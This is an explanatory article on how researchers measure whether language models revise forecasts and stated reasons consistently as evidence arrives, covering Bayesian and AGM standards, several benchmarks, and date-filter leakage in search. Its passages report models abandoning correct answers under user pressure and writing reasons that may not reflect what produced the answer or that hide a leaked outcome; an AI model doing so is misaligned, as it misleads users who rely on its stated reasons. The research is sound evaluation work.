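# Measuring whether language models reason consistently as a question is updated

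## What does it mean for a model's reasoning to be consistent over time?

A language model is temporally consistent if its answers and reasons change over time only as changes in the evidence warrant. Users can ask a model whether a bill will pass or a company will default, then ask the same question again as news arrives. Each reply contains an answer, often a probability, and usually some reasons. To measure temporal consistency, researchers check whether the differences among the replies match what changed in the evidence.

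Much of the research concerns reasoning models. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) describes these as models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to write a long intermediate text, called the reasoning trace, before they answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) distinguishes the trace from the final answer because recent models explicitly mark the boundary between them. Many models also give a rationale, a shorter justification that comes with the answer. The term "stated reasoning" covers both traces and rationales.

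Stated reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) use "explanation" for the supporting details around an answer. They note that these details describe why the answer is correct, which may not be why the model produced it. Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer, and researchers disagree about how faithful reasoning traces are. A model could write the same reasons on ten dates while something else determined the answer each time, so consistent stated reasons show only that the model's text is consistent.

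Forecasting is convenient for studying consistency over time because the evidence arrives in pieces and the outcome is eventually known. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026) give the example of a forecaster who puts the chance that OpenAI releases its GPT-6 model in 2025 at 55%, then raises it to 70% after reading a credible report that the company's chief executive has hinted at a major announcement. They object that most earlier tests recorded only one forecast per question. A few newer tests repeat their questions. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, for example, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) asked models the same five questions at eleven points in one conflict. In such tests, the evidence state is everything the model sees about a question at one point in time, and an update is any later occasion on which the same model answers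 the same question, whether or not there is new information.

### An invented example

Suppose someone asks a model on three dates whether a central bank will cut its interest rate by September. Central banks tend to cut when inflation is falling or the economy is weakening, so a strong job market counts against a cut.

| Date | New evidence | Probability of a cut | Reasons in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
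| 1 | Starting point | 0.40 | Falling inflation, strong job market |
| 2 | A weak jobs report | 0.55 | Falling inflation, weak job market |
| 3 | None | 0.55 | Political pressure, the currency |

Between dates 1 and 2, the probability rises by 0.15. One reason stays the same and the other reverses, which the jobs report explains. This looks like a justified revision, meaning a change that new evidence supports in direction and size, although whether 0.15 is the right size is debatable. Between dates 2 and 3, the probability stays the same but both reasons disappear. The third reply may be drift, meaning a change in answer, probability, reasons or the meaning of terms that no new evidence explains. However, politics and the currency may also have been in the news on date 2, and a short rationale leaves out most of what the model has read. The table alone is not enough to tell drift from revision,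 which requires a proper test.

### Answer, probability and reasons

The answer is the coarsest thing to track. If 0.5 is the dividing line, the model goes from "no cut" to "cut" between dates 1 and 2, and this change of answer is called a flip. Flips also happen without any news. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which models changed their answer when a user challenged it, reworded the question slightly, or asked again. But a count of flips includes a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 and misses a rise from 0.55 to 0.95.

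Probabilities allow a finer comparison. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) uses them to examine whether new information moves a model's probability in the right direction, how far it moves it, and whether the change depends on how the information and the question are worded. But the probability also depends on how it is obtained. According to earlier work reviewed in the same paper, models asked directly for a single probability tend to give values near 0% or 100%, and their stated confidence mostly falls between 80% and 100%. Researchers can instead calculate confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer. Yuan and colleagues tried both methods and found that neither was clearly better. It is therefore safer to speak of an expressed belief, meaning the probability that a model states or that a reader infers from its text, and to make no claim about the model's inner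 state.

Small variation between forecasts is also normal. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) notes that an election model is not worthless just because it gives a candidate a 48% chance on one run and 50% on the next. Similarly, if the central-bank model had given 0.53 on date 3, that should not count as drift.

Reasons are the hardest of the three to compare, and they can change independently of the other two. The answer and probability are the same on dates 2 and 3, so a record of only those would show no change. But after reading the date 2 reply, a reader would watch for the next jobs report, and after the date 3 reply, they would watch the exchange rate. The two replies also have different implications for later updates. If hiring recovers in August, an explanation based on a weak job market implies that the probability should fall, while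 one based on political pressure implies that it should hardly move.

### Within one account and between accounts

Philosophers who study degrees of belief separate norms for beliefs held at one time from norms for changing beliefs. *Bayesian Epistemology*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls these synchronic and diachronic norms, respectively. The main synchronic norm is that degrees of belief should behave like probabilities. In the entry's example, a person gives 0.75 to a proposition and 0.30 to its negation. That person would pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so the person spends $105, gets back $100 and loses $5 either way.

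The main norm for revising beliefs over time is conditionalization. On learning some evidence, a person should set the probability of every possibility it rules out to zero and scale up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1, which preserves their ratios. In the central bank example, the revision from 0.40 to 0.55 on date 2 multiplies the odds of a cut by about 1.8, from 2:3 to 11:9. This obeys the rule if the weak jobs report was about 1.8 times as probable given that the bank goes on to cut as given that it doesn't. Conditionalization doesn't determine the starting probabilities. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent starting point, so on their view two models could start at 0.40 and 0.70, both revise correctly, and still disagree all summer.

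There is no equally exact rule for written reasons, but research on juries comes closest. Hastie and Pennington, in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, propose that jurors turn the evidence at a trial into a story with causes and motives, then look for the verdict that best fits it. Jurors judge the story's coherence by how complete it is, whether its parts are consistent, and how plausible it seems beside other events they know about. We can ask much the same questions about a model's account of an interest-rate decision. A model's narrative coherence is how well its claims, causes and conclusion fit together, both within one account and from one account to the next.

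A model can easily give accounts that are each coherent but don't fit together. Kim and colleagues define an inconsistency as a set of statements that cannot all be true at the same time, and note that it can occur within one response or across several. Each of the three replies about the central bank reads sensibly alone, and only a reader who compares the third with the second will see that it leaves out the job market. Conversely, a model could repeat the same self-contradictory account word for word every week.

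Hastie and Pennington conclude that jurors are more swayed by a story's consistency and plausibility than an ideal evaluator of evidence would be, and give too little weight to the credibility of the sources and the strength of each inference. People who read a model's fluent answers presumably run a similar risk, so a coherent account still needs to be checked against its evidence.

### The Brier score, and what one date leaves out

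Accuracy needs its own measure. The usual one for probabilities goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions:

B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability for question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. If the central bank cuts rates, the model's forecast of 0.55 scores (0.55 − 1)² = 0.2025. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25, which Paleka and colleagues treat as equivalent to random guessing.

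The replies on dates 2 and 3 earn the same Brier score whatever the bank does, because the score does not depend on the model's reasons or its earlier forecasts. For example, a second model might give 0.90 on date 1 and lower it to 0.55 on date 2, after the weak jobs report. It would have moved the wrong way on the news, but its score on date 2 would equal that of the first model, which moved the right way.

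Scoring every date can still penalize a sensible update. If the bank leaves its rate alone, the score worsens from 0.16 for the 0.40 forecast on date 1 to 0.3025 for the 0.55 forecast on date 2, even though raising the probability was a sensible response to the report. Yuan and colleagues argue against judging an update by the final outcome for this reason. If the event happens, a model that guessed 100% early on thin evidence would beat one that held a defensible 55%. They instead compare each change with the change in an aggregate of human forecasts, which is a reasonable stand-in but can itself be wrong. Luck can decide the score on a single question, but it tends to average out over hundreds, so a forecaster who revises well should score better overall.

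You also can't tell from a model's current probability how it will respond to new evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with coins. An observer who starts by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, then sees k heads in n tosses, should estimate the chance of heads on the next toss as (k + 1)/(n + 2). One head in two tosses gives 0.5, and so do twenty heads in forty. After one more head, the first estimate rises to 3/5, or 0.60, but the second rises only to 22/43, or about 0.51, because it is based on more tosses.

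The same researchers tested whether language models keep track of that firmness. They gave nine models 64 tosses, either written out in order or summarised as counts, then added new tosses to measure how much weight the old evidence still had. An ideal observer would give it the weight of 64 new tosses in either form. The models gave it the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when they had the full record and 9 to 151 when they had the summary, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the counts were first written out in a reasoning step, the weight was 58 to 67 in both forms. These numbers won't carry over directly to news about central banks, which doesn't have an exact right answer as coin tosses do. They do establish that two equal probabilities can shift by different amounts when the same new evidence is added.

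*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) finds that consistency in how a model revises its forecasts "does not follow from aggregate forecast quality". Some of the paper's probes change only the order of the evidence. Others pair a supporting finding with its mirror image and compare their joint effect with their separate effects.

### Why the reasons matter to users

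People who use these models rely on the reasons the models give as well as the number. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 participants play hiring managers with an AI adviser. In the second half of the experiment, participants could see a rating of each candidate's personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI could not. Participants who saw only the AI's recommendation agreed with it 77.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% for those who also saw a brief version of its reasoning and 81.7% for those who saw a long version. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2% in the group that saw no reasoning, but by only 16.2% in the group that saw the brief version and 15.0% in the group that saw the long one. The task was artificial and the participants were not professional recruiters, but the design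 isolates the effect of showing the reasons.

In an experiment with 308 people, Kim and colleagues likewise found that explanations made participants rely more on a model's answers, including wrong ones. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but the evidence for this is limited because only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. Those contradictions also appeared within a single response, where a reader could spot them. A user who sees only the latest reply about the central bank can't spot a conflict between that reply and an earlier one.

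Researchers can also check consistency before the outcome is known. This matters because decision-makers often most want forecasts about distant events, which nobody can score for accuracy until the events happen. Paleka and colleagues instead look for forecasts that cannot all be right. If a model gives both the Democratic and the Republican candidate a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election, researchers can tell years before the vote that the two forecasts conflict. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks of this kind on questions that resolve in 2028. Their checks compare a model's answers to related questions at one moment, but researchers can also compare its answers to one question over time without knowing the outcome. An analyst could question the central-bank model's third reply on the day it appeared, without waiting for September.

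## When is a changed account drift, and when is it a justified revision?

An analyst judging the central-bank model's third reply has to know whether relevant evidence arrived after the second reply, and whether the answer or the reasons changed. Together, these two questions give four cases.

| | Answer and reasons stay the same | Answer or reasons change |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant new evidence | Stability | Drift |
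| Relevant new evidence | Possible failure to revise | Possible justified revision |

The move from date 1 to date 2 belongs in the bottom right cell, because a weak jobs report arrived and the model raised its probability. The move from date 2 to date 3 belongs in the top right, because both reasons changed without any news. If the model had repeated its date 2 reply on date 3, that would have been stability. If it had received the weak jobs report on date 2 and still answered 0.40 because of a "strong job market", that would have been a failure to revise. A measure that only counts changes would miss this failure, because it gives a perfect score to a model that never changes its answer.

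The entries in the bottom row are marked "possible" because new evidence doesn't always call for a new answer. If a weak jobs report and a jump in inflation on the same day cancel out, the model's reasons should change but its probability need not. A change that follows new evidence can also be wrong. If the model had lowered its probability to 0.25 after the weak jobs report, it would have revised in the wrong direction.

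It can also be hard to say whether evidence arrived, because for any question with a deadline, the passage of time is itself evidence. If the bank meets in July and leaves its rate alone, it has one fewer chance to cut by September, so the probability of a cut should usually fall even if the newspapers barely mention the meeting.

### Puzzles with a known right answer

Nobody can say exactly how far a forecast should move after a news story. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, avoid this problem by using puzzles whose right answer a program can compute after every message. In one puzzle, the model gets a list of possible rules about three numbers and must name every rule that is consistent with the clues. Suppose the list contains only "the numbers ascend" and "the numbers add up to more than 10", and the first clue is that 3, 8, 1 breaks the hidden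 rule. These numbers don't ascend, but they add up to 12, so only the first rule remains possible. If a later message corrects the clue to say that 3, 8, 1 obeys the hidden rule, the model must drop the first rule and restore the second.

The researchers count three kinds of failure:

- Failed Stay: only redundant clues arrive, so the right answer stays the same, but the model gives a different one.
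- Failed Update: a correction changes the right answer, but the model doesn't reach the new one.
- Failed Isolation: the model is right when it sees only the clues, but wrong once the researchers add irrelevant material, such as an appeal to authority.

Failing a Stay or Isolation test corresponds roughly to drift, and failing an Update test to a failure to revise. On the rule puzzles, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, failed 47% of the Stay tests, 60% of the Update tests and 84% of the Isolation tests. These rates overstate how often a single attempt fails, because a test counts as failed if any of three attempts fails. If the attempts were independent, 47% would mean a failure rate of about 19% per attempt. Stay failures also include cases where the model was already wrong and repeated its answer, which is an error but not drift. Larger models did better, but in a pilot with 135 rule puzzles that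 contained irrelevant material, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 still had error rates between 20% and 47%.

### When a word changes its meaning

The four cases assume that the model is answering the same question each time. Suppose that on date 2 the model gives 0.55 and uses "cut" to mean a reduction in the bank's main interest rate. On date 3 it gives 0.55 again, but its reasons now treat a public promise of lower rates as a cut. The model's account has drifted because the meaning of its key term changed, even though the unchanged probability and word make it look stable. If the bank made the promise without reducing the rate, a cut would have happened under the second meaning but not the first.

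Conversely, a model that widens its definition of a cut might go from 0.55 to 0.70 without changing its view of what the bank will do. The phrase "global war" raises the same difficulty in the conflict that Li, Li and Zhou studied. Text-similarity scores may miss such changes because the wording can be almost identical. It is safer to define the event in the question and check each reply against that definition.

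### A logical standard for revision

There is a strict standard for revising beliefs that a person either holds or doesn't hold. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published it in 1985, and it goes by their initials, AGM. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the theory represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything that follows logically from them. A revision takes this set and a new sentence and produces a new set. AGM doesn't prescribe a single procedure for this. It sets out postulates, which are conditions that any rational revision should meet. The six basic ones are, in plain words:

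- Closure: the new set includes everything that follows from it.
- Success: the new set includes the new information.
- Inclusion: the new set includes nothing beyond the old beliefs, the new information and what follows from them together.
- Vacuity: if the new information is compatible with the old beliefs, the person keeps all of them and adds the new information.
- Consistency: the new set doesn't contradict itself, unless the new information does.
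- Extensionality: two logically equivalent pieces of information lead to the same revision.

Suppose an analyst believes that inflation is falling and the job market is strong, then learns that the job market is weak. Success requires her to accept this, and Consistency requires her to give up the belief that the market is strong. Inclusion means she can't also conclude from the news that the central bank's governor is about to resign, unless that follows from something she already believed.

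Success is the most controversial of the six and matters most for chatbots. If a user writes "the answer is B" and the model treats this as the new information, Success requires the model to agree. It seems more sensible to treat the new information as "the user says that the answer is B", which the model can accept without changing its answer. Some later theories drop Success. In one, credibility-limited revision, a person accepts new information only if it belongs to a set of credible sentences, and otherwise keeps their old beliefs.

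*Updates in Answer Set Programming* cites an argument by Katsuno and Mendelzon that the AGM postulates suit new information about a static world, but not information that the world has changed. Forecasters get both kinds. A corrected figure for last month's jobs improves their knowledge of the same economy, while a surprise rate rise changes the situation. AGM also has no probabilities, so it cannot be used to judge a move from 0.40 to 0.55, and conditionalization is the better standard for that.

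The theory does help explain why reasons matter. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob expects Smith to vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When both learn that the party won't support the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, while Bob now expects her not to. Both revisions are reasonable given what each man believed before, so it's hard to judge whether a model's new answer is justified without knowing the reasons for its old one.

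*AGM-Bench* tests language models against this standard. It consists of 2,400 artificial reasoning scenarios with controlled logical complexity, in which new information may contradict what the model has already accepted. The researchers tested seven models on Success, Consistency, Inclusion, Vacuity, Extensionality and a sixth condition, Preservation, which they describe as the stability of unrelated beliefs. *Revisable Justified Belief* (2015) uses "Preservation" differently, as another name for Vacuity.

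All seven models usually accepted the new information (Success) and avoided contradictions (Consistency), but they systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation by changing more than they needed to. Over a series of revisions, they kept information that an earlier message had retracted, which is a failure to revise, and dropped beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect, which is drift. One reply could contain both mistakes, so it is better to apply the four-way classification to each claim than to the account as a whole.

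The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled single revisions better than the ordinary chat models but got worse faster as revisions accumulated. Both date from early 2025, so newer models may behave differently. Still, testing only one update is risky, because a model that does well on the first may not do well on the tenth.

### Changes under pressure from a user

In the simplest tests for drift, researchers challenge a model's answer without giving it new facts. Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, built MT-Consistency, a benchmark of this kind with 700 multiple-choice questions. They took the questions that a model first answered correctly and challenged its answers for eight rounds. The eight kinds of challenge included "Are you sure?", an insult, a wrong suggestion and a claim that most people disagree. In one experiment they repeated the same challenge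 every round, and in another they used all eight in random order.

Their main measure, the position-weighted consistency score, gives the most weight to the early rounds:

PWC = s₀ + γs₁ + γ²s₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹sₙ₋₁

Here n is the number of rounds, and each s is 1 if the model is correct in that round and 0 if not. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1/2, which guarantees that each round counts for more than all later rounds combined. With γ = 0.45, the value the researchers use on their public scoreboard, three models might score as follows over four rounds:

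| Correct in each round? | Share correct | PWC |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes, no | 75% | 1.65 |
| No, yes, yes, yes | 75% | 0.74 |
| Yes, no, no, no | 25% | 1.00 |

The third model beats the second even though it is right in only one round. Li and colleagues justify the weighting by arguing that early changes can do more harm in high-stakes settings. The weighting would be a poor fit for forecasting, because people act on the latest forecast and the first one matters least by the time the question resolves.

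A model that was more often right at first did not always keep its answers longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest share of correct first answers, 85% compared with 78% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o had a higher consistency score, 1.69 compared with 1.51, where the maximum is about 1.82. On average, GPT-4o first changed its answer at about round 7, and Claude at about round 4.

The eight challenges may not all be free of evidence. "Are you sure?" contains none, but a user's claim to be an expert is a kind of testimony and might deserve a little weight. The benchmark also can't distinguish firmness from stubbornness, because every conversation starts from a correct answer. A model trained never to yield to users would get a perfect score, even though it would also reject every valid correction.

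*Who Flips?* (2026) removes the social pressure and shows models only a written argument for a different answer. Seven leading models changed their answers between 17.5% and 97.3% of the time. The argument's length made almost no difference on average. When told that they had written the argument themselves, all seven models changed their answers more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average. Who wrote an argument doesn't affect whether it is sound, so these extra changes look like drift. The other changes are harder to classify, because an argument can point out something the model had overlooked.

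Models can also drift when nobody challenges them. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) tests for this by asking a model a question, having it carry out a task, then asking the question again. The model rates its agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. A move towards the opposite side counts as positive, and a move further in the original direction counts as negative, so a change from 70 to 55 scores +15, as does a change from 30 to 45. Averaging the raw changes would cancel these two out, and the model would appear not to have moved.

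### Slipping back to the present day

A model can lose track of the period that a conversation is about. If someone asks who was Britain's prime minister in 2012 and then asks "Who was the deputy prime minister?", the second question is also about 2012. *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (Atri, Johnson and Hartvigsen, 2026) tests whether models keep to the period in such conversations. Its benchmark, ChronoScope, contains 1,469,628 chains of questions generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts with dates. Most chains have two questions, but some have as many as eleven.

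The researchers define drift narrowly, as giving the present-day answer to a question whose historical answer is different. They measure how often this happens under three conditions: with correct earlier answers in the conversation, with the model's own earlier answers, and with no earlier conversation.

| Model | Correct earlier answers | Model's own earlier answers | No earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
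| GPT-4 | 16.3% | 21.5% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.7% | 25.4% | 32.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.6% | 28.4% | 34.6% |

The last column is the baseline, where the model sees a follow-up question without the conversation. It can't know which year the question refers to, so the present day is a sensible guess. Adding the conversation with correct answers should eliminate these guesses, but it removed fewer than half of them, even for GPT-4.

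Atri and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their claim that present-day answers are the dominant type of error. The six other models they tested, including Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek-V3, got 69% to 77% of all answers wrong even with correct earlier answers in the conversation, but their drift rates were only 2% to 8%, so most of their mistakes must have had some other cause. The evidence for drift is much stronger for the three models in the table. GPT-3.5 was about as accurate as the best of the other six but gave present-day answers several times as often.

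### When does a commitment break?

A count of changed answers doesn't show when they changed. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) studies the timing with a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, a model replied either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow", and eating ended the run. The offer never changed and the larger reward came closer with every step, so a model with good reason to wait at step 1 had at least as much reason at step 15. The researchers collected 84,540 runs from eight models, varying the character the model played, whether it could see other players' actions, and whether it had to question itself before acting.

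They analysed the results with survival curves, which medical researchers use to show how many patients are still alive at each point after a treatment. Here the curve shows the share of runs in which the model is still waiting. The standard Kaplan–Meier method multiplies together the fractions that get through each step:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

At each step, n is the number of runs still going and d is the number in which the model gives up. If the model gives up in 6 of 100 runs at step 1 and in 4 of the remaining 94 at step 2, then S(2) = 0.94 × 0.957 = 0.90. The method can also handle runs that drop out for other reasons, which would help in forecasting, where some questions resolve before the model has changed its answer.

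Models gave up at the first step in about 6% of runs, and at some point in about 17%. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini had a low, steady risk of giving up, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite tended to give up immediately, and Llama 3.1 8B had a second period of risk near the end. At any given step, the odds of giving up were 8.65 times as high for a model playing a child as for one playing an adult. Requiring a model to question itself first raised the odds by about 10%.

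The reasons also changed over time. In runs that ended within the first few steps, 42.6% of the rationales appealed to impulse or craving. In runs that ended in the last few, 16.0% did, and 19.7% appealed to tiredness or boredom. Language models don't get tired of waiting, and Bogdanov and colleagues think it most likely that the models have learned how people write about self-control. They classify the rationales as text and don't assume that the rationales caused the decisions.

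Rationales with a higher density of reasoning words were slightly more likely to be contradictory. The researchers counted a rationale as contradictory if it contained statements both for waiting and for eating, which happened in 0.43% of the rationales with the lowest density and 1.89% of those with the highest. But the correlation was tiny, at 0.04, and the two measures overlap because words such as "but" and "however" count as reasoning words and also tend to appear when a writer weighs two options. The finding is a reason not to treat elaborate reasoning as a sign of reliability, but it's weak evidence that reasoning causes inconsistency.

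### Separating the effect of evidence from the effect of the model

MT-Consistency, ChronoScope and the marshmallow test add no relevant evidence, so they can detect drift but not a failure to revise. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) is designed to measure both. It distinguishes a person who changes their mind because of new evidence from one who does so because a chatbot keeps nudging them. The benchmark contains 2,400 simulated histories of a user's conversations with a chatbot, each with 10 to 50 sessions, on health, politics, personal values and products. Some sessions introduce new evidence, while others apply conversational pressure without any. Human annotators rated the user's beliefs after every session on scales from −1 to +1, and the tested model had to estimate those ratings.

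The most useful of their measures is the Evidence Sensitivity Index:

ESI = (share of evidence sessions with an update) − (share of pressure sessions with an update)

An update is any change of more than 0.15 in the model's estimate. A model that updates in 70% of the evidence sessions and 20% of the pressure sessions scores 0.5 on the index, and a model that always or never updates scores 0. When the models could look up earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63, GPT-4o 0.42 and the small Llama 3 8B 0.19. The index doesn't check the direction of an update, so a model that moved the wrong way after every piece of evidence could still score well.

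BeliefShift mainly measures how well a model tracks a user's beliefs, and provides little evidence about whether the model's own answers are stable. The conversations are written in advance, so the tested model never talks to the user and cannot change the user's beliefs. A low score therefore shows only that the model misread them. The subtraction would work just as well for a model's own forecasts, though. Researchers could measure how often a forecast changes after relevant news, and subtract how often it changes after irrelevant news.

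### Measuring random variation first

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so two replies to the same prompt can differ. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) reports how much stated probabilities varied across repeated replies to an identical prompt, in four model setups and four datasets. The standard deviation averaged about 0.10 and ranged from 0.04 to 0.17 depending on the setup and dataset.

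This is enough to cast doubt on the central-bank example. If single answers have a standard deviation of 0.10, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 0.10 × √2, or about 0.14. The rise from 0.40 to 0.55 after the weak jobs report is barely larger, so it could easily be chance. If the analyst instead asked ten times on each date and compared the averages, the standard deviation of the difference would fall to about 0.045, and a rise of 0.15 would be hard to explain by chance.

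The repeats should be in separate conversations. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a control in which researchers asked each of 500 mathematics questions nine times without any challenge in between. This control is a good check on the effect of the challenges, but a model that sees a question again in the same conversation also sees its earlier answers, and may treat the repetition as a hint that they were wrong.

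Repeating the prompt doesn't reveal how the model reacts to small changes in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer 14.9% of the time. When they instead paraphrased a sentence in each question, the answer changed 14.1% of the time. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant, so the first rate alone isn't evidence of gender bias. The researchers recommend comparing every edit of interest with a harmless edit of about the same size, question by question. In a forecasting test, the equivalent would be to add an irrelevant news story of the same length as the relevant one.

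The same precaution applies to reasons. The model's date 3 reply mentioned political pressure and the currency, but its date 2 reply mentioned neither. If the analyst asked ten more times with only the date 2 evidence, and four replies mentioned either politics or the currency, the date 3 reply would probably be another sample from the same mixture of reasons. If none did, the case for drift would be much stronger.

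## How is a model tested on the same question as evidence accumulates?

Researchers can follow a model's forecasts in real time, but a question about September's interest rate then takes until September to score, and nobody can repeat the test on a model that comes out in October. A replay gets around this by showing a model past evidence in date order, as if the outcome were still unknown. For the central-bank question, it would work like this:

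1. Choose a question with a clear answer, such as whether the bank will cut its main rate by September.
2. Fix the dates on which the model will answer, for example the first of each month from April to August.
3. Freeze the evidence for each date, so that on 1 June the model sees only what people could have read by 1 June.
4. Decide what the model remembers from one date to the next: nothing, its last forecast, or a set of notes.
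5. Collect a probability and a rationale on each date.
6. Score every forecast against the outcome, which the model never sees, and compare each reply with the one before.

Most of the difficulty lies in freezing the evidence and choosing the memory.

### Questions and dates

*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) took its questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, two prediction markets. Traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a crowd's forecast. The researchers wanted questions that left a model room to revise its forecast, so they dropped any with a price below 10% or above 90%, and any due to close within 48 hours. They kept 150 of the 6,754 questions screened, and 109 of those 150 were about sports and culture. They chose the questions while the outcomes were still open, so hindsight couldn't affect the choice.

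*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Polymarket events that had already resolved, and one of its filters relies on hindsight. If the market price of the correct answer moved by less than 0.50 in total, the filter keeps the event only if that price rose on balance. This removes some events in which the news misled traders, so the remaining set favours events where later evidence helps. The bias is probably small, because this filter and another for near-certain events together removed only 45 of 423 evaluation events.

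The choice of dates also matters. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) asked for forecasts at 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 99% of each market's life, while Tao and colleagues collected evidence every two days. Ye and colleagues used from three to ten dates per question, setting the number at roughly the square root of the number of available days, so a question with 36 available days got six dates. They divided the days into equal stretches and picked one day from each, favouring days when the market moved or newspapers published a lot. This helps include days when a forecast should change, but a test for drift also needs quiet days, when the forecast should stay the same.

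### Why date filters fail

The easiest way to freeze evidence at the forecast date is to search the web today and limit the results to pages from before that date. The danger is leakage, where later information reaches the model through search or training data.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved questions, with roughly 100 pages per question. For 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page gave away the answer. They found four ways this happens:

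- A publisher updates an old page. A missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- An old page displays new links. A 2016 article carried a snippet about a missile launch in December 2023.
- A page reports the wrong date. One that claimed a last update in 2020 mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023.
- A page leaves something out. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran up to 2025 contained no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

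They then gave the model gpt-oss-120b different sets of these pages for 93 questions where Google had returned a page with the answer. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with the pages that leaked most. Leaks would improve the average score over all questions by less, since not every question has a leak.

A search restricted to old, unedited pages can still leak information about later events, because today's search engine ranks the results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "October 7" restricted to pages from before 2022. The top results included articles about conflict in the Middle East, although the date became associated with the Israel–Hamas conflict only in 2023. A similar search for "June 18" returned mostly neutral pages about the date.

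Tao and colleagues could measure the problem directly, because they had saved what the search services returned while their questions were open. After 60 of the questions had settled, they ran the same searches again with each service's date filter switched on. A language model that knew the outcomes judged whether the results all but stated them:

| Search results | Questions with the outcome all but stated | Brier score of Gemini 3.8 Flash |
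|---|---|---|
| Saved while the question was open (Tavily) | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, filtered search after settlement | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, filtered search after settlement | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, filtered search after settlement | 43% | 0.194 |

The 10% in the first row is mostly false alarms and facts that were already public, so the judge slightly overcounts leaks. The leaks still made an ordinary model look far better than the prediction markets, whose prices scored 0.176 on the full set of questions.

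Leakage is especially harmful to a test of consistency. A model that has seen the outcome has no reason to change its forecast, so its forecasts will be steady and accurate from the first date. It may also write plausible reasons that never mention the leak.

Lee and colleagues relied on a date filter, and their results show how hard it is to rule out leakage afterwards. Web search helped all ten models most at the last checkpoint, just before the market closed. Either fresh news or leaked outcomes would produce this pattern. Their score also divides a model's error by the market's error, which is small near the close, so late differences look larger than they are.

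Researchers have frozen evidence in several safer ways. Tao and colleagues save live search results, which guarantees that every item was available at the time, but nobody can later run a search that the researchers didn't think of. Ye and colleagues let models search 18.8 million stored news articles. Most of these carry the publisher's date, so an article rewritten after that date but before the archive copied it could still leak later information. The researchers had a language model check for this. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) combines a news archive with live web pages screened by a language model. The screening model is given neither the question nor the answer, so the screening can't favour pages that support one side. It withheld 16.0% of about 300,000 pages. The study used a single forecast date, but the method allows a series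 of dates.

### What the model already knows

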